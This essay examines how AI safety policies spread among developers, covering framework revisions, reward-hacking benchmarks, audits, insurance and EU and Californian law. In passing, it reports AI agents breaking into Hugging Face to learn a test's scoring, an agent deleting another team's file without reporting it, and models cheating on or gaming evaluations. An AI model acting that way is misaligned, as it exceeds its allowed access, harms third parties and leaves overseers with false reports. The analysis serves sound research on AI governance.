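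The break-in seems to explain only part of this. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence of Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the attack. Under the company's framework, that evidence alone was enough reason to slow down.

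Outside pressure had begun even earlier, in June, when the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The table groups the changes by how closely the evidence ties them to the break-in.

| Change in 2026 | Evidence that the break-in caused it | Other explanations |
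| --- | --- | --- |
| Request to stagger GPT-5.6 (June) | None, since it came first | Government concern about security |
| Limits on code and internet access in research clusters (July) | Strong: they came immediately and addressed the same danger | Few |
| Two-week pause and hold on the largest training run (August) | Moderate: OpenAI cited the break-in among its reasons | The evidence about Astra |
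| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Weak: this model also tended to exceed its instructions | Customers' needs and political pressure |

A better test would compare OpenAI with developers that had similar models but no such accident. Anthropic would not be a clean comparison because, after OpenAI's disclosure, it reported evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The timing suggests that one company's accident may lead others to check their own records.

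After the break-in, OpenAI knew more about the danger and so had more to gain from better monitoring, but it still needed weeks to secure its systems. Limited capacity can therefore hold back even a strongly motivated developer for a while.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit came too late to have caused the pause or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI may have expected legal trouble. A large judgment would raise the expected cost of skipping safeguards for other developers, while a small settlement could lower it. Companies may also disclose less about accidents if their disclosures become evidence against them.

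Oversight by a government regulator may help safety changes last after an accident. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its plants. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (Askell et al., 2019) cites the institute as an example of companies cooperating because an accident at one of them hurts them all. According to the paper, experts generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar program in the chemical industry. A likely reason is that the nuclear program has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties.

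### Leaders' beliefs and staff pressure

The two developers in the game are identical, but real developers behave very differently even when they face the same rivals and courts. Competition alone cannot explain that, so they must also differ in what they value, what they believe, or how much a practice costs them.

Askell and colleagues assumed that AI companies care only about profit to see how bad things could get. They did not believe this, and they warned that treating companies this way can make it true. To a chief executive who believes that an untested model could cause a catastrophe, the outcome in which nobody tests will seem much worse than the $30 million in the table.

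In the autumn of 2026, Sam Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). That same autumn, the company's chief scientist called for AI development to slow down (Cawley, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*, 2026). Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) titled their article about the company's appeals *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

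On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before taking AI past agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and said its own pause had hurt it competitively.

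A developer that wanted to be careful but did not trust its rivals would ask for this, but so might one that wanted to look responsible or slow its rivals down. The summer pause makes it more believable that OpenAI was sincere, because OpenAI lost time by pausing. Sincere concern does not always lead to restraint, though. Leaders who fear AI and think their rivals are reckless have a reason to stay ahead of them, and Anthropic justified dropping its pledge partly on those grounds.

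Employees can also push a company toward caution. Beaumont reports that OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because its researchers raised concerns. Skilled researchers have leverage because rivals would hire them. The threat of losing staff worth $20 million to the company over the release of an untested model would influence its decision as much as an expected legal bill of that size. But employees who own shares lose money when a launch is delayed. Employees also disagree with one another. In November, Axios found some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI who thought training should stop and others who thought the problems were fixable.

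Even if incentives determine whether organizations adopt safety practices, capacity can matter because it makes adoption cheaper. Suppose the expected legal cost of skipping the tests is $12 million, too little to make either developer test. Developer A then reorganizes to finish the tests sooner, which saves it $15 million. The saving and the legal cost add up to $27 million, more than the $25 million needed, so A now tests whatever B does. B still skips the tests, so an observer would see two companies in the same market, both able to test, but only one testing.

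A difference between two developers at one moment therefore cannot show whether incentives or capacity matters more. Watching how an organization responds when its incentives change but it otherwise stays much the same is more informative. Anthropic's retreat comes close to such a case, since the company dropped its pledge to pause without any obvious loss of money or skill. A court ruling or law that suddenly made skipping a practice expensive for everyone would allow the opposite test. Laggards that complied within weeks must have already had the capacity, while those that tried and failed probably lacked it.

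## When is adoption only on paper?

Adoption is only on paper when a company publishes a safety policy but makes the same decisions it would have made without one. Outsiders rarely see those decisions, but they can compare each new version of a policy with the company's public account of the changes and test the models it sells.

### Policies for display

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations keep many rules and offices that seem to have little effect on their work because they have to look well run to the people who give them money, customers or legal approval. An organization adopts the structures these people regard as proper, whether or not they help. If the structures would get in the way of the work, the organization keeps them separate from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In American schools, which became one of their main examples,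 districts closely controlled who counted as a qualified teacher but seldom inspected what happened in the classroom.

A safety policy can exist only on paper without anyone lying. The staff who wrote it may believe in it even if the engineers training the next model have never read it. But this decoupling of policy from practice lasts only if outsiders don't look too closely, so the theory predicts that AI companies will be more willing to publish policies than to accept inspection. That was the pattern up to the end of 2025. By then twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and none of the frameworks promised that outside evaluators could report freely. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in, which counts against decoupling at those two companies, although both keep some control over what the evaluators publish.

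Decoupling, or having a policy without following it, should be worst where the pressure to have the policy is strong and following it is burdensome. A company with little organizational capital can still write a framework in a few weeks. The number of published frameworks may therefore reflect outside pressure more than the adoption capacity in Horowitz's theory.

### Why the frameworks look alike

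Six years after Meyer and Rowan, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organizations in the same field come to resemble one another even when nobody knows whether their shared methods work. Organizations are coerced by governments and other powerful organizations, they imitate successful peers when unsure what to do, and their professional staff share norms learned in the same schools and networks. Farrell's explanation of the Irish army relies on imitation and shared professional norms.

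If coercion matters most, companies should publish frameworks when governments ask and do about as much as they are asked. The publication dates fit this prediction. Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks in *Silent Revision*, and seven of the companies published their first one between February 3 and 17, 2025, around the Paris summit that the Seoul signatories had accepted as their deadline. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, whose promise to explain changes follows California's law almost word for word.

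Regulatory coercion can lower a company's safety standards as well as raise them. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Microsoft described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

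If latecomers imitated the leaders, they would copy the leaders' rules, including the loopholes. In October 2024, Anthropic gave itself room to loosen safeguards if a rival lacked them, and OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind formally allowed itself to consider comparisons with competitors when making release decisions. But the three companies faced the same competition and could have reached the same idea separately.

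Practices that spread through professional norms should be the least likely to exist only on paper, because specialists who believe in a practice have a reason to carry it out even when nobody is checking. Published documents are poor evidence of whether they do. G42's framework, which SaferAI helped to write, shows that experts can carry a template from one company to another, but it doesn't show whether G42 follows it.

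### Counting unannounced changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how openly companies revise their frameworks. Zhu split the older version of a framework into commitments, meaning statements of what the company will, may or intends to do. Zhu then compared these with the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded any new commitments.

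A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force did not.

Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own explanation of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if someone who read only the explanation would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the company named the commitment, or its general type, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number silent, then

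strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M.

Microsoft's revision, for example, contained 21 material changes. The company announced three, partly announced five (including the new update schedule) and did not mention 13. The share of unannounced changes is 86% (18/21) if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 62% (13/21) if they don't (the lenient rate).

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. For eight of the pairs, the company had published some explanation. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is therefore 30%, and the strict rate, which also counts the partly announced ones, is 64%.

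These averages leave out the revisions that companies did not explain at all and those they documented most fully. xAI made 88 material changes over four revisions and explained none of them. Counting these changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. Anthropic has published "redlines", copies with every edit marked, for five of its revisions. Zhu checked one redline and found five material changes, all marked, although Anthropic did not announce two of them in its written summaries.

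The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides a document, because a company that describes its changes by theme will leave out more of them if each theme contains many small commitments. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Some edits to frameworks don't come with a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework file but kept the version number 1.1. It had deleted a few words, so the framework no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most capable existing ones.

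### Are companies quieter about weakening a promise?

Across all twelve pairs, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share is partly due to a coding rule that counts a change as a weakening if it strengthens a commitment in some ways and weakens it in others. Without these mixed changes, the share is 70%.

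The figure also excludes 173 new commitments. If each counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only 48% of all material changes. Counting them all is probably too generous, because a new commitment can be trivial, but the additions show that the frameworks did not only shrink.

Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict standard, they failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold as a substantial speedup in AI progress over 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". It dropped the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped its promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, and left this out of its twelve-item changelog. Companies did disclose some weakenings openly. Meta's changelog, for example,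 lists a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.

Zhu thinks decoupling explains an incomplete changelog better than simple oversight does, because an organization that maintains a policy partly for display has reason to advertise what it adds and be quieter about what it loosens. Oversight could still play a part. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, and argued that specialization kept any one part of the agency from seeing all the ways it had departed from its own standards. People writing a changelog may likewise remember the themes of a revision and lose track of the details, but then they should forget changes that strengthen the policy about as often as changes that weaken it. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything, and the writers may just be proud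 of the new rules.

The difference nearly disappears under the lenient standard. Companies were completely silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the overall difference comes from partly announced changes, which make up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Partial announcements could still be a form of decoupling, since a word like "adjusting" lets a company disclose a change without admitting a retreat. But the argument then depends on the distinction between announced and partly announced changes, which the coders found the hardest to draw.

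Most of those coders were AI models. Anthropic's Claude helped code all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45. Claude also coded the whole set three more times, and the results disagreed with Zhu's often enough that Zhu re-examined 249 commitments, checking them against another round of coding by Claude. These corrections lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%.

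Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on which ones the companies had announced. On that second question, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion. The two models still found that companies had failed to fully announce more than half of the changes in the sample, so the broad finding is more reliable than the exact percentages. However, Zhu was the only person who coded the data, and models from one family may make the same mistakes. The study also includes revisions by the company that makes these models.

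A more basic difference between the study and the theory is that Meyer and Rowan wrote about organizations whose work departs from their policies, while Zhu compared policies with what companies said about them. Whether a company announces changes to its framework doesn't show whether it follows the framework.

### From "would" to "may"

xAI's framework shows how much a small change of wording can do. Stelling and colleagues compared the versions from February and August 2025. In February, xAI committed itself to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it promised only that it "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It replaced "would" with "may" in several other places too. Where it had earlier committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, it now wrote "we may notify".

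Zhu counted 17 commitments that the revision weakened or removed, 10 that it strengthened and seven that it added. The February document was a draft, so xAI could argue that it had never finalized those promises. But xAI did not publicly explain what it had changed or why, so readers had to find the differences themselves.

A company that promises to invite an outside red team but never does is breaking its own policy. It can fix this by weakening the policy to say that it "may" invite one, without changing what it does. An auditor who then checks the company against its current framework would find nothing wrong.

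### When a weaker rule is no loss

Some safety commitments are too weak to be worth keeping. In December 2025, xAI's policy was to accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In June 2026, the company replaced this threshold with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable, allowing a margin of security. Zhu codes the change as a weakening, correctly under the study's rules. But a model that lied in 49% of cases could have passed the old test, so the public lost little protection, although it did lose the ability to check whether xAI had kept its rule.

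Stelling and colleagues point out that companies may revise a commitment because they have learned it was badly calibrated. A company can also tighten its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes. OpenAI seems to have changed its practices before its written policy in 2026, when it expanded the monitoring of its internal models while still rewriting its framework.

California's law may even encourage companies to promise less than they do. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore change "will" to "may" in the framework, even if the staff intend to carry on as before. The threat of fines is unlikely to be the main reason for xAI's August 2025 revision, since the law took effect only in January 2026.

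The law also requires a company to justify a material revision, but not to list each commitment it changed. In Zhu's data, the strict rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made companies less open, but there is no sign yet that it made them more open.

A company correcting a bad rule has good reason to explain what was wrong with it. Anthropic did this at length in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause, but it never mentioned that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Silence about a change is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the company has stopped doing what it promised.

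### Do better policies go with better-behaved models?

If safety policies affect how companies build models, developers with stronger policies might sell models that behave better. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which allows a rough comparison. One of its tests measures "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

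The tasks are fairly ordinary. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. The table shows some of the results beside the scores SaferAI gave the developers' frameworks in 2025.

| Developer | Framework score | Cheating rate of selected models |
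| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 33% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | 16% | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The two developers with the best frameworks also have the models that cheat least, as one would expect if the policies mattered. But the cheating rates of Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from Google DeepMind, differ by about 55 percentage points, more than the 50 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Unless Google DeepMind's policy changed enormously between the two Gemini models, most of the difference between them must have come from something other than policy.

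How a company trains each model is probably the main reason some models cheat more than others. Britain's AI Security Institute has studied models that break the rules of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute found this behavior depends substantially on specific training techniques, and not just on how capable a model is. Safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes such as biological attacks, so a developer could follow its framework fully and still sell an agent that cheats at office work. It could also train its agents not to cheat for purely commercial reasons, because customers want the work done.

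The rates are also uncertain. Faisal puts the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.2% to 7.8%. Models that recognize a test may behave better than they would in real use, and cheating can be hard to spot. AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

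Other tests give a different ranking. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Judging company policies by that test would make Google's look much better.

OpenAI's record also shows how loosely policies and behavior can be connected. Its framework had the second-highest score when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how a test was scored. Four months later, it released the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's test. A more direct way to check for decoupling would be to take a single promise, such as letting outsiders red-team a model's safeguards, and find out whether the company kept it.

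## How could safety practices reach the developers that lag?

A developer may lag because it lacks the means to carry out a safety practice, does not know how, gains too little from it or does not believe in it. Free tests and experienced staff help with the first two problems but do little about the others. A law can change what a developer gains and can make even one that does not believe in a practice comply, though sometimes without really adopting the practice.

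Help alone will probably not get the largest lagging developers to adopt safety practices. Several of them have skipped practices that cost almost nothing, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, which suggests that they lack motivation more than resources.

### Sharing the cost of tests

The cost of safety practices can be an obstacle for developers that train models cheaply. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a training cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. That figure excludes earlier research, but a $5 million set of dangerous-capability evaluations would have added about 90% to it.

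Developers can share the cost of designing tests, although each still has to run them. If a set of tests costs D to design and R to run, each of n developers that share the design pays

D / n + R.

If a safety practice costs $4 million to design and each developer spends $1 million to run it, a developer working alone pays $5 million, while ten developers that split the design cost evenly pay $1.4 million each.

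Developers first have to agree on what to test for. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, proposes replacing companies' differing danger thresholds with a common list of "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model that cannot write working code cannot run a complex cyberattack by itself. Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum reach an initial agreement, which standards bodies would then turn into a formal standard. A laggard could adopt the result without inventing its own thresholds. But standards bodies work by consensus, which is slow, while leading developers revise their frameworks often.

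The forum is a natural place to start because its members already run such tests. It has set up a safety research fund with an initial $10 million, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Anyone can read its published reports, but members share more sensitive information among themselves, and they are mostly the companies that need help least. Competition law also limits how they can cooperate. Rivals can compare testing methods with fairly little legal risk, but an agreement to delay their products could break the law.

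Government institutes can help companies outside the forum. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for building and running evaluations, and developers can use it without sharing information with competitors. Free software makes a lack of money a weaker excuse for not testing, but developers still need staff who know which tests to run and what the results mean.

### What people have to learn together

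A company can copy a rival's safety framework in an afternoon, but it needs much longer to learn how to get a model's best performance on a difficult test. The table gives a rough judgment of what companies can learn about each practice from a document.

| Practice | What a document can pass on | What takes working together | Danger in sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Checklists, known attacks, automated tools | Inventing new kinds of attack | Medium: attacks work until developers fix the flaws |
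| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Scoring rules, general test design | Getting a model's best performance, judging unclear results | High |
| Staged deployment | Stages and conditions for moving between them | Recognizing early signs of misuse | Low |
| Outside assessment | Contracts and redaction rules | Finding what matters in a company's records | Medium: trade secrets may leak |
| Binding rule to stop | The rule itself | Using it against the wishes of senior managers | Low |

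Evaluations are the most dangerous safety practice to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain useful instructions for making one. The techniques that bring out a model's best performance on a dangerous task also often improve its performance on ordinary tasks, so a developer that teaches a rival to test well may help it build a stronger product. American scientists faced a similar problem with nuclear locks, because explaining the more complex designs risked revealing secrets about the weapon.

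Cybersecurity companies publish general advice and share details only within trusted groups. AI developers could do the same, or a trusted evaluator could run a secret test on a lagging developer's model and report only the result. That keeps the test secret, but the developer does not learn how to run it.

Know-how also spreads when people change jobs. Many AI researchers can do this easily because California generally does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a rival. Anthropic's founders, for example, brought their experience from OpenAI. But they already cared about safety, so their success is weak evidence of what a hired specialist could do at a company whose leaders are indifferent to it.

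### Finding enough auditors

Outside evaluators can bring expertise to a company that has none. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program for auditors and legal protection for those who work in good faith. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, because they fear that audits will otherwise become a formality.

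One recommended safeguard is a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction. This would help keep auditors independent, but it could slow the spread of know-how, because the people best able to audit a frontier developer have often worked at one.

Demand for auditors is about to rise sharply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at the start of December 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the task force (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The deadline follows a pact that six American companies signed in September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes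 the pact as part of a self-regulatory approach. With so little time, a developer that lags may hire whichever auditor is available and settle later what the auditor is allowed to see.

### Procurement and insurance

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments refuse to buy AI systems from developers that have not passed an audit, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defense. This could reach some of the developers that lag, because the Future of Life Institute reports that both xAI and Mistral, which failed its latest index, are seeking defense partnerships.

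Procurement can also reward the less careful company. According to the institute, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost the contract. A ministry that wants fewer limits on how it uses a model may not enforce safety practices well.

Insurers can encourage safety practices by charging lower premiums to developers that adopt them. Suppose an audited developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim and an unaudited one has a 3% chance. Their expected claims are $5 million and $15 million a year, so an insurer could charge the audited developer up to $10 million less, which would pay for a substantial audit.

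For insurance to spread safety practices, insurers have to know what they are covering. Some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to answer these requests quickly and to require their AI vendors to carry explicit coverage. Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a market for AI insurance.

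The larger difficulty is that insurers usually set prices from records of past accidents, and frontier AI has few. Even a well-priced policy covers damage only up to a limit, so the premium doesn't reflect the risk of damage beyond it. The arguments for both procurement and insurance rest on experience in other industries, and neither approach has yet had a real trial with frontier developers.

### What European and Californian law require

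The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Euronews considers that this change made Brussels the world's top AI regulator (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The bloc's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes, impose fines and have a model taken off the market, according to Gao's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

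Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the safety and security chapter concerns only the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk.

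California's main law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The table compares the duties it places on large developers with those in the European safety chapter.

| | EU safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to comply | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations |
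| Safety framework | Follow one, and send it and each update to the AI Office | Publish and follow one, and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exemptions | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used it |
| Organization | Assign responsibility for risk, with enough resources | Describe internal governance and protect whistleblowers |
| Accidents | Report serious incidents to the AI Office | Report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
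| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The European fines are more likely than California's to change a large company's decision. Suppose skipping some tests is worth $25 million to a developer with $10 billion in turnover. The maximum European fine is $300 million, so a one-in-twelve chance of paying it would cancel the gain. California would have to prove 25 separate violations to do the same. Under either law, an investigation may also drive away customers and staff.

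Each law leaves out some developers that lag. Small companies fall below California's revenue limit, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, below both laws' computing thresholds. The EU can still classify such a model as posing a systemic risk if its abilities warrant it.

### Who signed the Code?

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*,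 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

A company that does not sign the Code still has to obey the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such companies must prove compliance in another way, preferably by comparing their measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing therefore saves work, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

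Signing the Code does not reliably show what a company does. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the four that signed the whole Code average 1.82 points and the four that signed none of it average 0.89. But the institute gives companies credit for signing, and there are two large exceptions to the pattern: Meta refused to sign and came fourth, while Mistral signed and came last. Signatories do not have to publish their full frameworks, so Mistral may have sent the AI Office documents that the public has not seen.

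Mistral continues to make safety commitments. In November 2026 it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a pledge to build shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks effective enforcement.

### Why a law can produce a document without the practice

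An official can check in minutes whether a company has a safety framework, but needs access, expertise and time to check whether its engineers follow it. A law that regulators enforce mainly by reading documents therefore rewards companies for writing good documents, and makes it easy for them to have policies they don't follow.

The eighth commitment of the EU's Code requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee the managers whose work creates a risk, while a risk officer monitors them and internal auditors check everyone's work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these people must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power, and that the company must promote a healthy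 risk culture. Assigning these responsibilities addresses a real weakness, since most published frameworks describe no senior executive for risk. But a company shows that it has assigned them by describing them in its framework, which doesn't prevent it from naming a risk officer whom everyone ignores.

A signatory can skip the required outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that companies typically have the information needed for that comparison only for their own models. An established developer can therefore use the exemption more easily than a newcomer. The shortage of auditors also gives a reluctant company an excuse, so training more of them would make the requirement harder to avoid without amending the law.

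Zhu recommends that California and the EU require companies to list every commitment they change, as Anthropic's marked-up copies nearly do already. That would make it harder for companies to weaken their promises quietly, but it would not reveal whether they had kept them.

Regulators are starting to ask developers harder questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a risk officer has no power. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

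These powers still depend heavily on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. The newsletter also describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

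### What would the American proposals add?

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give government officials or independent organizations a direct role in testing models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. None has passed. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

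| Proposal | Who checks the models | Main power | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Advanced models need approval before release | Depends on the quality of outside verifiers |
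| SAFE AI Act (draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address companies that adopt safety practices only on paper. Its evaluators would test models both before internal use and before release, so they could examine a system like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Developers would then gain more from safety practices that now mostly benefit other people.

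The draft act's delay is a serious weakness. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The draft has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Licensing would also pressure companies that sell in the United States, but it could not delete copies of a foreign model's weights that people had already downloaded.

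### Developers that object to the practices

Developers of open-weight models argue that openness is a form of safety. Like Mistral, they value outside scrutiny and distrust private decisions by a few companies. They also point out that a hospital or government can run an open model without sending data to a foreign company, and argue that an open model somewhat behind the frontier does little extra harm when people can already use stronger ones.

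The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the company that runs a stronger closed model can monitor its users and cut them off. But the disagreement is partly about which models developers should release with open weights. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, citing security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

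The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. It exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Open-weight developers might accept a rule of this kind more readily than a rule that treats all open releases as failures. The rule could require them to test a version of the model deliberately retrained to cause harm, and to publish the weights only if the result is acceptable.

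Other critics think the current practices prove little, whoever adopts them. Some doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and see the tests as a burden that favors rich companies. Mistral's leaders have at times dismissed such risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some critics who do fear a catastrophe also think little of the tests. The institute's reviewers called companies' best efforts to control very advanced AI "entirely inadequate" and warned that "detection is not prevention".

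Some evidence supports these critics. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, and warn that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early. If the leaders' practices don't work, pressing lagging developers to adopt them could spread false confidence.

The best reply would be to measure how much the practices miss. Suppose two red teams attack the same model independently, and that one finds a flaws, the other finds b, and m of the flaws are the same. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the total number is about

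a × b / m.

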